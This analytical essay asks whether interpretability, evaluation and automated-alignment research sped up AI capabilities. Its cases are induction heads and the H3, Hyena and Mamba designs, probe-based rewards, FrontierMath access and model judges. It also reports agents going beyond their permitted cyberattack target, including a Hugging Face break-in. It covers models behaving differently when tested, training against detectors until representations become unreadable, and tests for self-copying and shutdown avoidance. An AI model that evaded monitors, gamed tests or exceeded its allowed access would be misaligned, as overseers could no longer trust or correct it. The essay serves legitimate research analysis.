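A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a transformer, components called attention heads determine which earlier tokens the model uses to predict the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict the token that followed it. If a story mentions "Marie Curie" and later reaches "Marie", the induction head makes "Curie" a more likely prediction. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that did not appear in training.

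Two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds information about the previous token to each token, so "Curie" is marked as having followed "Marie". When "Marie" appears again, the second head locates the token with that mark, "Curie", and copies it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads, a simple mechanism, might explain most of a model's in-context learning, which is its ability to learn from the text in front of it. This ability lets a user teach a model a task with a few examples and no further training. The team worked at Anthropic and gave safety as its reason for the research. They argued that people who understand a model's internal structures might be able to fix today's problems more systematically and anticipate later ones.

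Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers as they trained, and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, models suddenly became much better at in-context learning, and induction heads formed at the same time. When the researchers altered the network so that induction heads could form earlier or later, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, and the researchers called it preliminary.

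Later work supports the causal claim in somewhat larger models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights reduced their performance on an artificial prediction task to chance. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but still beat chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little or no harm.

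### From induction heads to H3

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), a group mostly at Stanford, investigated why state space models were worse at language than transformers. A state space model needs less computation because it updates a running summary of the text with each token instead of comparing every token with every other. The group tested two such models on a pair of toy tasks. In the induction task, a special symbol appears partway through a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must output the letter that followed it the first time. In the recall task, the string is a list of letters paired with numbers, and the model must output the number that belongs to the last letter.

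Both state space models did badly, especially at induction. The team concluded that the models couldn't reliably remember what came after a particular token or compare tokens far apart, and then designed a layer called H3 to do both.

Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later ends with "a". One part of H3 stores the previous token. When that token is "a", a multiplication passes the current token, 3, to a second part, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" appears again, another multiplication outputs the 3.

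The toy scores in the table are for small two-layer networks. The perplexity scores are for networks of about 125 million weights predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity measures roughly how many equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The last column shows the results after the team put two attention layers into the network.

| Network | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
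|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5% | 25% | | |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | |

Gated State Spaces had been 3.4 points behind the transformer. H3 cut that gap to 0.4 points without attention layers, and beat the transformer by one point when it had two.

But with two attention layers added, Gated State Spaces also beat the transformer and finished only 0.2 behind H3. Attention layers can do the copying that H3 was designed to do, so a network that has a few of them gains much less from H3's design. This matters because the models that companies later released are mostly mixtures of this kind. The comparison covers only one small network size, though, and the difference might have grown or shrunk at larger sizes.

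### What the cheaper designs save

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3 a few months later. Fu, Tri Dao and Christopher Ré worked on both papers. H3 alternates between mixing information across the whole text and multiplying the result by another signal computed from the input. Hyena repeats this pattern any number of times, and H3 is the version with two rounds. Poli and colleagues also made the induction and recall tasks harder, for instance with larger vocabularies, and used them to choose between designs.

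Standard attention compares every token with every other, so 8,192 tokens take 8,192², or about 67 million, steps. Hyena and H3 need on the order of n log n steps for n tokens. The base-2 logarithm of 8,192 is 13, so that is about 106,000 steps, or 630 times fewer. For 65,536 tokens, standard attention takes 4.3 billion steps, and Hyena and H3 take about 1 million.

The measured savings were much smaller. Hyena was about twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention at 8,192 tokens, and 100 times as fast at around 65,000. The counts leave out how much work each step involves and how well it suits the chip. Fu and colleagues explain that chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices, which attention uses well and the usual way of running a state space model doesn't. They had to write a new algorithm to use those circuits.

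The gain was modest for ordinary text lengths. On passages of about 2,000 tokens, a Hyena model with 335 million weights used 20% less training computation than a transformer to reach the same performance. Poli and colleagues tested only language models with fewer than a billion weights, while GPT-3 already had 175 billion. In early 2023, Hyena was a promising small-scale result, well short of the advance in leading models that Hendrycks had asked for.

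### Mamba and the hybrids

The main successor was Mamba, which Albert Gu and Dao published in December 2023. In Mamba, each token determines what the model stores and forgets, whereas earlier state space models treated every token the same way. Gu and Dao took parts of Mamba's basic block from H3 and used an induction task to explain and test the new mechanism. Dao worked on all three designs, and each paper includes a task based on Anthropic's finding.

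*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, published three months before Mamba, predicted that H3 and Hyena probably wouldn't bring advanced AI much sooner and that this type of design was unlikely to become the state of the art. Chan was even more skeptical in a comment, saying that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but that as far as he knew none of those advances had contributed to the best models or kept working at larger scale.

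The prediction has held up only in part. Pure state space models haven't replaced the transformer. Hybrids, which use attention in some layers and a cheaper method in the rest, have done much better. Nvidia released the Nemotron-H hybrids in 2025, and that October IBM released Granite 4.0, which has about nine Mamba layers for each attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaced attention in three quarters of its layers with a method that builds on both Mamba and older research, and Alibaba kept this approach in Qwen3.5 in 2026. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) already listed state space models among the competitive alternatives to the transformer.

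These are serious commercial models, so Chan's statement that nothing had survived scaling no longer holds for this family of designs. It is harder to say whether the best models use these designs, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish how they build their leading models.

### Did the designers need the finding?

The researchers who built H3 and Hyena confirmed to Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability work, specifically the induction heads paper, was a core motivation. The Hyena paper's acknowledgements say the work "would not have been possible without" several things, including research on how transformers work.

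Besides supplying a test, the finding by Olsson and colleagues gave researchers a reason to think that induction mattered for real text. Many toy tasks have nothing to do with language, and a team can waste months improving a model at the wrong one. Poli and colleagues also cite the finding as evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can do, which made it reasonable to look for a replacement that needs less compute. H3 resembles an induction head in that both begin by giving each position access to the previous token. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues use Anthropic's account to sketch how attention could solve the recall task, and they point out that the first layer of this solution does roughly what H3's first component does.

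However, the recall task came from other work, and it exposed the same weakness. Gated State Spaces scored 78% on it, while attention scored 100%. That gap was weaker evidence of a problem than the near-total failure at induction, but it would probably have been enough to start a team looking for a remedy. The other ingredients also came from elsewhere. Fu and colleagues took the multiplications from an existing form of attention that needed less compute, and the state space models from research unrelated to interpreting transformers. Another team had already combined state space layers with attention.

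Interpretability probably saved this group some time, perhaps months. Its effect on today's hybrids looks smaller, because the attention layers do much of the copying and the difference in the 2022 test was only 0.2 points. The general warning that interpretability would inspire capabilities work had already come true when Hobbhahn and Chan wrote it down. This case doesn't meet Hendrycks's standard of "decisively influenced", because the designers could probably have managed without the finding.

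### Influence through intuitions and careers

Interpretability research could also have influenced capabilities work in diffuse ways that citations don't record. In the 2024 discussion of the rocket analogy, one participant said nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major contribution to capabilities that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The same participant warned against treating a paper that introduces a technique as evidence that the technique is any good.

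Another participant was willing to bet against this because of Chris Olah, who has led much of the best-known interpretability research. His articles have shaped how many people picture a neural network, and those people presumably make better decisions as a result. The participant compared the articles to a popular linear algebra textbook, which has surely helped machine learning even though nobody can point to a model that exists because of it. The sceptic replied that the most useful intuitions seemed to come from elsewhere, and asked for an interpretability paper that had changed how people think about capabilities. The sceptic added that companies tend to underfund work whose benefits are so widely spread, so diffuse influence wouldn't explain why they pay for interpretability.

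In April 2023, two commenters on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* had a similar argument and nearly bet on it. They discussed asking good machine learning engineers which articles and papers had most helped them improve. One offered even odds that none of Olah's interpretability work would be among the ten most common answers, and expected practical advice about debugging and software libraries to top the list. The other thought Olah's influence was important and expected several of his pieces in the top hundred, but wanted odds of two to one, and so put the chance of a top-ten place below half.

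The survey would be cheap and would give better evidence than either person's impression. But it would measure only what engineers believe helped them, and an engineer may remember an illustrated article for years without ever using it at work.

The argument about careers is easier to check. A participant in the 2024 discussion thought that many young researchers choose interpretability partly because it teaches skills that lead to well-paid engineering jobs, and that companies like to hire interpretability interns because some of them will later move to capabilities. Another doubted that Google DeepMind hires with this in mind but found it plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. A third suggested that interpretability attracts people who already enjoy engineering, in which case the field may not be adding to the supply of engineers. Following a few hundred people who started in interpretability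 and a similar group who started elsewhere would show whether more of the first group went on to work on capabilities.

We cannot tell from present evidence whether interpretability has had a diffuse influence on capabilities, but any such influence may grow. One commenter on Soares's post had assumed that engineers improve models by trying changes and keeping what works. A conversation with Habryka and others raised the possibility that this will become too expensive as models get larger, giving engineers a reason to look for ideas in interpretability. According to Sharkey and colleagues, as of January 2025 developers still generally trained, tested and debugged AI systems without relying on any understanding of their internal workings.

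### Using a model's insides to train it

In 2023 Nanda, who had co-written the induction heads paper, suggested that using interpretability to assist RLHF could easily improve both alignment and capabilities. In February 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published a method along these lines. It uses probes, which Hobbhahn and Chan had considered relatively safe.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Earlier research had shown that this activity often contains signs that a model is making something up, even when the model states it confidently. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used such signs to reduce invented facts in Gemma 3, an open Google model with 12 billion weights.

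The team first had Gemma answer questions about subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search, then checked the individual claims. The team used the results to train one probe to find factual claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it. Two more probes scored how well Gemma did this, and their scores formed part of the reward in reinforcement learning.

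The reward probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processed Gemma's text. The model in training could therefore raise its score only by writing something different, not by disguising its own internal activity.

The full system reduced invented facts by 58%. Most of that came from the apparatus around the model:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with.
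- 35 came from putting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which kept later sentences from building on an early mistake.
- About 13 came from fixing individual false claims.

For every 100 false claims the original model made, the trained model made about 90 without help from the probes and about 42 with the whole system running. The 42 also depends on generating 32 possible corrections each time and choosing the best. With the same monitoring and corrections but no extra training, the original model made around 31% fewer false claims.

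The low cost may turn out to be the more important result. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's own summary of the paper, puts the cost of training at about $2,500 for some 360 steps. The same money would have paid for three to five steps with Gemini and web search as the judge. Companies still need rewards for tasks that have no automatic checker, and a probe can provide them cheaply. But these probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so they mainly make an existing judge cheaper to use and don't provide one for questions that Gemini and a search engine can't answer.

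Whether this is a capability leak depends on the definition. Gemma's scores on standard tests didn't fall, and the team doesn't report a rise, so by Hendrycks's measure this is close to a pure safety gain. But a model that invents fewer facts is easier to sell. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* also describes a plan to control what a model learns from each example. For instance, a model trained on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang should learn the mathematics without the slang. The company expects such control to let models learn from much less data and make far better use of computing power. Those would be large capability gains if they materialised. Goodfire also says it isn't trying to build a superintelligence that improves itself. It now markets a platform called Silico, which it says lets customers "make targeted interventions to improve performance".

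Other experiments with internal signals have had mixed results. *mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for rl* reports raising Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model, from 64% to 83% on a test of school mathematics. The reward combined correct final answers with signals from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into features people can label. Rewarding correct answers usually helps by itself, so interpretability can't be credited with all 19 points. A version that scored the same features once per attempt instead of at every token reached 76%, which is a more useful comparison. *Control Reinforcement Learning* reports improvements from steering a Google model with 2 billion weights through its internal features. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* reports that choosing robot actions that scored much higher on internal features didn't make the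 robot succeed more often, perhaps because those features accompany success without causing it.

### Would leading companies adopt it?

Goodfire's plans drew criticism from people who want to keep interpretability for inspecting finished models. They argue that if developers train a model against a tool that reads its internal representations, the model may learn representations the tool can't read, a danger Hobbhahn and Chan had described in 2023. Goodfire reports that its probes still worked on Gemma after substantial training, and suggests using some interpretability methods for training and keeping others for inspection. Goodfire's result covers one small model and one kind of mistake. A model with a reason to deceive might be much harder to keep readable.

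In February 2026 Nanda defended research of this kind. He argued that all training rewards an imperfect substitute for what developers want, and that nobody yet knows whether internal signals are worse substitutes than outward behaviour. He added that using internal signals might be the only practical way to reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reason. He was more worried about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes, because these might eventually produce a model that no probe can read.

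Nanda said he would be very surprised if companies used model internals to train their leading models in the near future, because they would have to alter complicated and highly optimised training systems. A commenter answered that companies could add a simple version to post-training without much trouble. Nanda partly agreed, saying this version would be fairly annoying to add, rather than very annoying as he had thought. Someone then replied that it would take a few days at most to build. Nanda also noted that the reward models used in RLHF are already much like probes, since they produce a score from a network's final layer.

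So the engineering obstacle looks smaller than he first suggested, and adoption depends more on how well the method works. A company that saves as much as Goodfire did will have a strong reason to use the method but little reason to disclose it.

### Building models that people can read

Goodfire tries to interpret ordinary models, while Guide Labs builds models to be easier to interpret from the start. Its *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) announced Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights that makes its predictions partly through labelled concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". The company used an automatic system to label the model's training text with more than 33,000 concepts. Users can see how much each concept contributed to an output, and can strengthen or weaken its influence without retraining the model.

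Guide Labs says that capability and interpretability can improve together, meaning that both improve as models get bigger, not that interpretability makes models more capable. When the company trained models with and without the concept system on the same amount of computation, the models with it were slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap stayed about the same as computation increased a thousandfold. This fits Casper's observation that methods for making networks interpretable often make them perform worse.

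Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, ahead of Llama 2's 48.2, although Meta had used about twice as much computation for Llama 2. Its lead depends on one test of school mathematics, on which Steerling-8B scored 44.4 and Llama 2 scored 13.1. Without that test, Llama 2 would be slightly ahead, at 54.0 to 52.9. Newer models trained with more computation scored between 60 and 67. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of the concept system, because the models also learned from different data. The company's experiment with matched pairs of models is much better evidence, and it shows a small loss in performance.

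A company might still accept that loss to get a model it can correct quickly. Interpretability research would then help the company sell the model without increasing what the model can do.

### Evidence that would settle it

Soares's prediction remains untested, because it depends on interpretability succeeding. Sharkey and colleagues found in 2025 that the field had produced few tools that make the best systems safer in practice. The field hasn't produced a large, clearly attributable capability gain either, so the verdict on his claim about the order is "not seen". One commenter on his post thought that even if he was right, it would be worth having capabilities arrive six months sooner if everyone could easily look inside their models.

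For H3, the team's notes from 2022 would help most, because they might show whether Fu and Dao had chosen the recall task and noticed what state space models were missing before they read Anthropic's paper. For the hybrids, a company could train two large models with the same few attention layers that differ only in whether they use H3's way of comparing tokens or the older state space layers. If they performed equally well, the interpretability finding would have contributed almost nothing to the designs now in use.

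Testing Soares's claim would require a new experiment. A company could ask two teams with equivalent staff, money and computing power to make the same model safer and more capable, but give only the first team interpretability tools. If the first team fell behind on safety but pulled ahead on capability, and this kept happening as the tools improved, Soares would have been right about the order.

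## Evaluations: did tests for danger become training targets?

Safety researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or carrying out long projects without supervision. The results help companies and governments decide when they need stronger precautions. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Open Philanthropy points out that any promise to act once models reach a threshold depends on measuring their abilities accurately. But engineers also measure abilities they want to improve, and they can often use a good test of a skill to train models in it.

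There is no public evidence that a leading company trained its models on the best-known outside tests. Research on using models to judge other models' answers is more closely connected to capabilities, because companies now use such judges in training.

### Two things called model evaluation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. "Model evaluation" can also mean using a model as the evaluator, usually to judge another model's work.

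Engineers can use a capability benchmark as a target, trying changes to training and keeping the ones that raise the score. They can also train directly on a task suite, because it supplies the tasks and scoring that RLVR requires. Finally, they can copy the evaluators' elicitation methods, meaning the prompts, tools or further training that get a model to show its full ability. Barnes describes elicitation at ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. The team wrote a little code that let a language model run programs and act as an agent. It then asked whether anyone could get the model, with fine-tuning if necessary, to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

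Elicitation can greatly change a model's score. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with a proprietary alternative, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Evaluators now seem to have more to learn about elicitation from companies than companies have to learn from them.

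A model that judges work can leak by supplying a reward for tasks that have no automatic check.

### Warnings and replies from 2023

In 2023 Christiano argued that ARC Evals should publish more about what language models could do. The group had just described some of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude, but had left out the transcripts, the design of its agents and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. He wanted it to eventually share much more of this. He said that people who disagreed had mostly not set out their arguments, so his reply is better documented than their warning.

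He accepted that publishing could speed up AI in two ways. People who had underestimated the models might invest more, and better evaluations might show researchers what to work on. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were still five to ten times larger than the harm. He argued that the people pushing hardest for progress already knew their models well, so publication would mostly inform everyone else. He also thought that recent progress had come from larger models and greater efficiency, and hadn't depended much on detailed knowledge of what models could do.

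That last point was more convincing in 2023 than it is now. When companies train a model by reinforcement learning on thousands of tasks, the choice of tasks helps determine what it learns, so it helps to know where the model fails. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano hoped that developers would build agents out of simple steps that people could read. A commenter correctly expected more end-to-end reinforcement learning on complicated environments, but still thought that sharing the information was good overall.

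In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan worried that companies would train models against published tests as well as deception detectors, so they advised keeping some evaluations in reserve. Such training could stop a test from detecting danger even if it didn't make models more capable.

### FrontierMath

The best-documented case of a company having access to a benchmark is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI built it to measure progress, not specifically to detect danger, and OpenAI paid for it. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and received the solutions to all but a planned set of 50.

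Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know this. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and got it shortly before OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had achieved a record score. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing o3 on withheld problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

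Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems, and OpenAI said it hadn't used them to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing makes this plausible for o3, since Epoch only began creating the problems around September 2024. Later models are a better test because OpenAI had much longer to use the problems.

The best score on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was about 5% when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the only remaining problem that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

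OpenAI had 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20 completely. If OpenAI had trained on the 28, its models should have done better on them than on the other 20. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model | Solved, of the 28 OpenAI had | Solved, of the 20 withheld |
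|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

All three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen. Those problems may be easier, which could hide a small benefit from access to the others. Running a rival company's model on both sets would show how much the sets differ in difficulty. But the success rate on the withheld problems more than doubled between the first model and the third, and leaked solutions can't explain that.

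On the easier Tiers 1 to 3, though, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Epoch found that this difference wasn't statistically significant. Even if it was real, having the solutions would account for only about eight points of the overall 50% score. OpenAI had the questions for all of these problems, so this comparison can't detect any benefit from seeing the questions alone.

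Access can explain even less of Astra's result. If Epoch withholds about the same share of the revised Tier 4, a model that scored 97.6% must have solved at least 94% of the withheld problems. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra also leads on a combined score for mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI's models have also solved problems that nobody had solved before, so there were no solutions to train on. Epoch has since made a benchmark of unsolved problems. Burnham describes 68 of them in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, all still open in August 2026.

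OpenAI could also have benefited by using FrontierMath to decide which training methods worked. That would improve its models on withheld problems too, so the table can't rule it out. But OpenAI paid for the benchmark because it was already interested in mathematics, and every leading company was training models on mathematics by 2025. FrontierMath may have made some of OpenAI's decisions easier, but the company's models would have improved at mathematics anyway. The verdict on the fear that OpenAI would train on the problems is "not seen".

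### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, comes closer to a test for danger. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then sees which of them a model can complete. It fits a curve to the model's success rate:

P(success) = σ( β (log h − log t) )

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the function used to train reward models in RLHF. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure, according to 53AI, a Chinese site that reposts articles about AI.

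A single number that keeps rising is an attractive target, and tasks that take a person many hours would be valuable for training. METR keeps most of its longer tasks private, but in 2024 it published seven machine learning research tasks. Companies could have trained on those, though none is known to have done so.

The timing of progress gives a little evidence that companies weren't training on METR's tasks in particular. METR's measure began rising 40% faster in October 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, had already sped up by 90% in April 2024. If companies had been training on METR's tasks, METR's measure should have pulled ahead of the broader index. It sped up less and later, though the two scales are too different for this to prove much. Both changes came at roughly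 the time that reasoning models arrived and companies began using more reinforcement learning.

METR can test whether a model was trained on its tasks by writing new ones that take people just as long. A model that did much worse on the new tasks was probably trained on the old ones. It is harder to tell whether companies aimed to raise METR's time horizon without using its tasks. They certainly wanted agents that could finish longer jobs, because customers pay for that, so proof would require internal records showing that a company chose one training method over another because of its effect on the time horizon.

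### Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, launched Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies can train their agents, and its founders want to automate all work. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch and responded on its behalf in the dispute over FrontierMath's funding.

Skills from evaluation work carry over easily to building training environments, because both require realistic tasks and scoring that a model can't cheat. Anyone who worried in 2023 that evaluation work would supply people and methods for capabilities work could point to Mechanize as an example, though nobody seems to have predicted such a company in print.

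The example is imperfect because Epoch studied trends in AI rather than trying to align models, though funders worried about AI risk supported it. Capabilities would also probably have advanced almost as fast without Mechanize. Anthropic alone has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, and larger data companies sell them too. Mechanize would matter more if its environments taught skills that others couldn't, but its customers have little reason to disclose that.

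### Training against safety tests

OpenAI has published results that make Hobbhahn and Chan's warning easier to check. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

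Astra may really be better at respecting limits, or it may have learned to behave well in situations that resemble this test. The score alone isn't enough to tell which. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misbehaviour during reinforcement learning and uses them when deciding whether to continue or change a training run. If engineers keep adjusting the training until those signs disappear, they are selecting for a model that doesn't show them, even if the test results are never used as a reward.

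OpenAI has some evidence that its tests remain useful. It studied models that often reason about how they are being tested, and found that these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better on the tests also tended to do better in real use.

Companies do use safety tests to guide training, as Hobbhahn and Chan expected. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has produced models that are only good at passing the tests. Following the advice to keep some tests in reserve would settle the question, provided that people outside the company wrote those tests and ran them after training had finished.

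### Models that judge other models

Since before ChatGPT, alignment researchers have wanted models to evaluate work, because people struggle to spot mistakes in long or difficult answers. In 2022 an OpenAI team trained a language model to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. Larger models could also use their own critiques to write better summaries without a supervisor.

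OpenAI did something similar for computer code in 2024. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them as a reviewer would, which gave the team examples with known faults. The model trained on these examples, CriticGPT, sometimes reported bugs that weren't there, but on mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. OpenAI intended the model to help the contractors whose ratings are used in RLHF, so any success would also have improved a commercial product.

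These critics advised people, who still made the final judgement. Anthropic had already gone further in December 2022 with Constitutional AI, an alignment method in which a model used a list of written principles to judge which of two answers was less harmful. The model's choices replaced human ratings of harmfulness as the source of a reward.

By 2025 companies were using the same idea to make models more capable. The Chinese company Moonshot had its Kimi K2 model score its own answers against lists of criteria on tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result. DeepSeek trained a model to grade mathematical proofs, then used the grades to train another model to write proofs. Automatically checking the final answer isn't enough to grade a proof, because a proof can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. For its 2026 work on invented facts, Goodfire used a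 stronger model's judgements to train the probes that supplied the reward.

A judge can be useful without being very good. Suppose a model answers correctly 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 27 correct ones and 14 wrong ones, so 66% of the accepted answers are correct. Training on those is far better than training on all 100. But long training may teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, as with the reward model in RLHF.

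Ren and colleagues argued in 2024 that many methods for supervising strong models were ordinary capability improvements. That now looks right for model judges. The companies' methods descend partly from alignment research, since Constitutional AI and the reward model in RLHF both came from people working on safety. But they also draw on work like OpenAI's in 2021, which trained models to check solutions to school mathematics problems only to get more of them right. Once a model could read an answer and explain what was wrong with it, any company that didn't have enough automatic checks had an obvious reason to try using it as a judge.

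The prediction therefore came true, at least partly because of the agenda, and alignment research may have made the method available some months earlier. Critique models deserve less credit than Constitutional AI because there is little public evidence that developers used their critiques as a reward in training leading models. Research notes from Moonshot and DeepSeek might show whether either team started from the alignment papers.

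### Would a perplexity limit favour reinforcement learning?

A newer proposal would use a capability measurement to slow AI down. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they had made a specific improvement in understanding and monitoring their models.

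The logarithm of perplexity, the text-prediction score used to compare H3 with transformers, is also called the pre-training loss:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI moved to a model at about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing these figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he thought that shared safety measures were worth it. This is much the same trade-off that Christiano had defended for ARC Evals.

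In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data on the company's behalf but saw three drawbacks. Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Companies could make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. And a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

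The first drawback is well supported, and Pachocki had mentioned it himself. The table shows Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, as given in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

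A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies have already changed direction in this way once. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how they turned to reinforcement learning when scaling up pre-training stopped producing much progress. No rule made them switch, but a limit would give them another reason to. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that existing pre-trained models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the limit because it would slow progress somewhat and could lead to a broader standard.

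How much a limit would slow progress depends on how fast models improve without better pre-training. Ivanov estimated this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. With perplexity held constant, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models (with a margin of error from 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit would at most halve the pace. It would slow progress less if companies responded as Kaplan predicts.

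Kaplan's prediction can't be tested until at least one company adopts a limit. Reinforcement learning was already growing, so further growth wouldn't be enough to confirm it. The company would have to shift computing power, staff and training environments into reinforcement learning faster than it did before the limit, and faster than rivals without one. Its models' scores at a given loss should then rise faster too. If the company's spending on reinforcement learning only followed its earlier trend, Kaplan would have been wrong that the limit would push it to invest more.

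The second drawback he lists could also prevent the third. If companies can easily make their loss look worse, they have little need to change how they train. Auditors would therefore have to check the reported losses before anyone could tell whether the limit had pushed companies towards reinforcement learning.

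## Automated alignment research: did AI help capabilities work first?

Some alignment researchers hope to hand most of their work to AI. Critics warned that a system able to do alignment research could also do capabilities research, and would probably be useful for that sooner. They were right that AI would help capabilities research first, and the plan's leading advocate had expected much the same. But there is little sign that his plan led AI companies to automate their research.

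### The Superalignment plan

OpenAI set out the best-known plan for automating alignment research in *Introducing Superalignment*, published in July 2023. The company gave itself four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead a new team with 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" first, then run it on a huge scale to align stronger systems.

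Their main reason was that people can't reliably supervise something much smarter than they are, so methods like RLHF would stop working. To make the first automated researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI to help supervise AI, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside the network. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models and check that its tests detected them.

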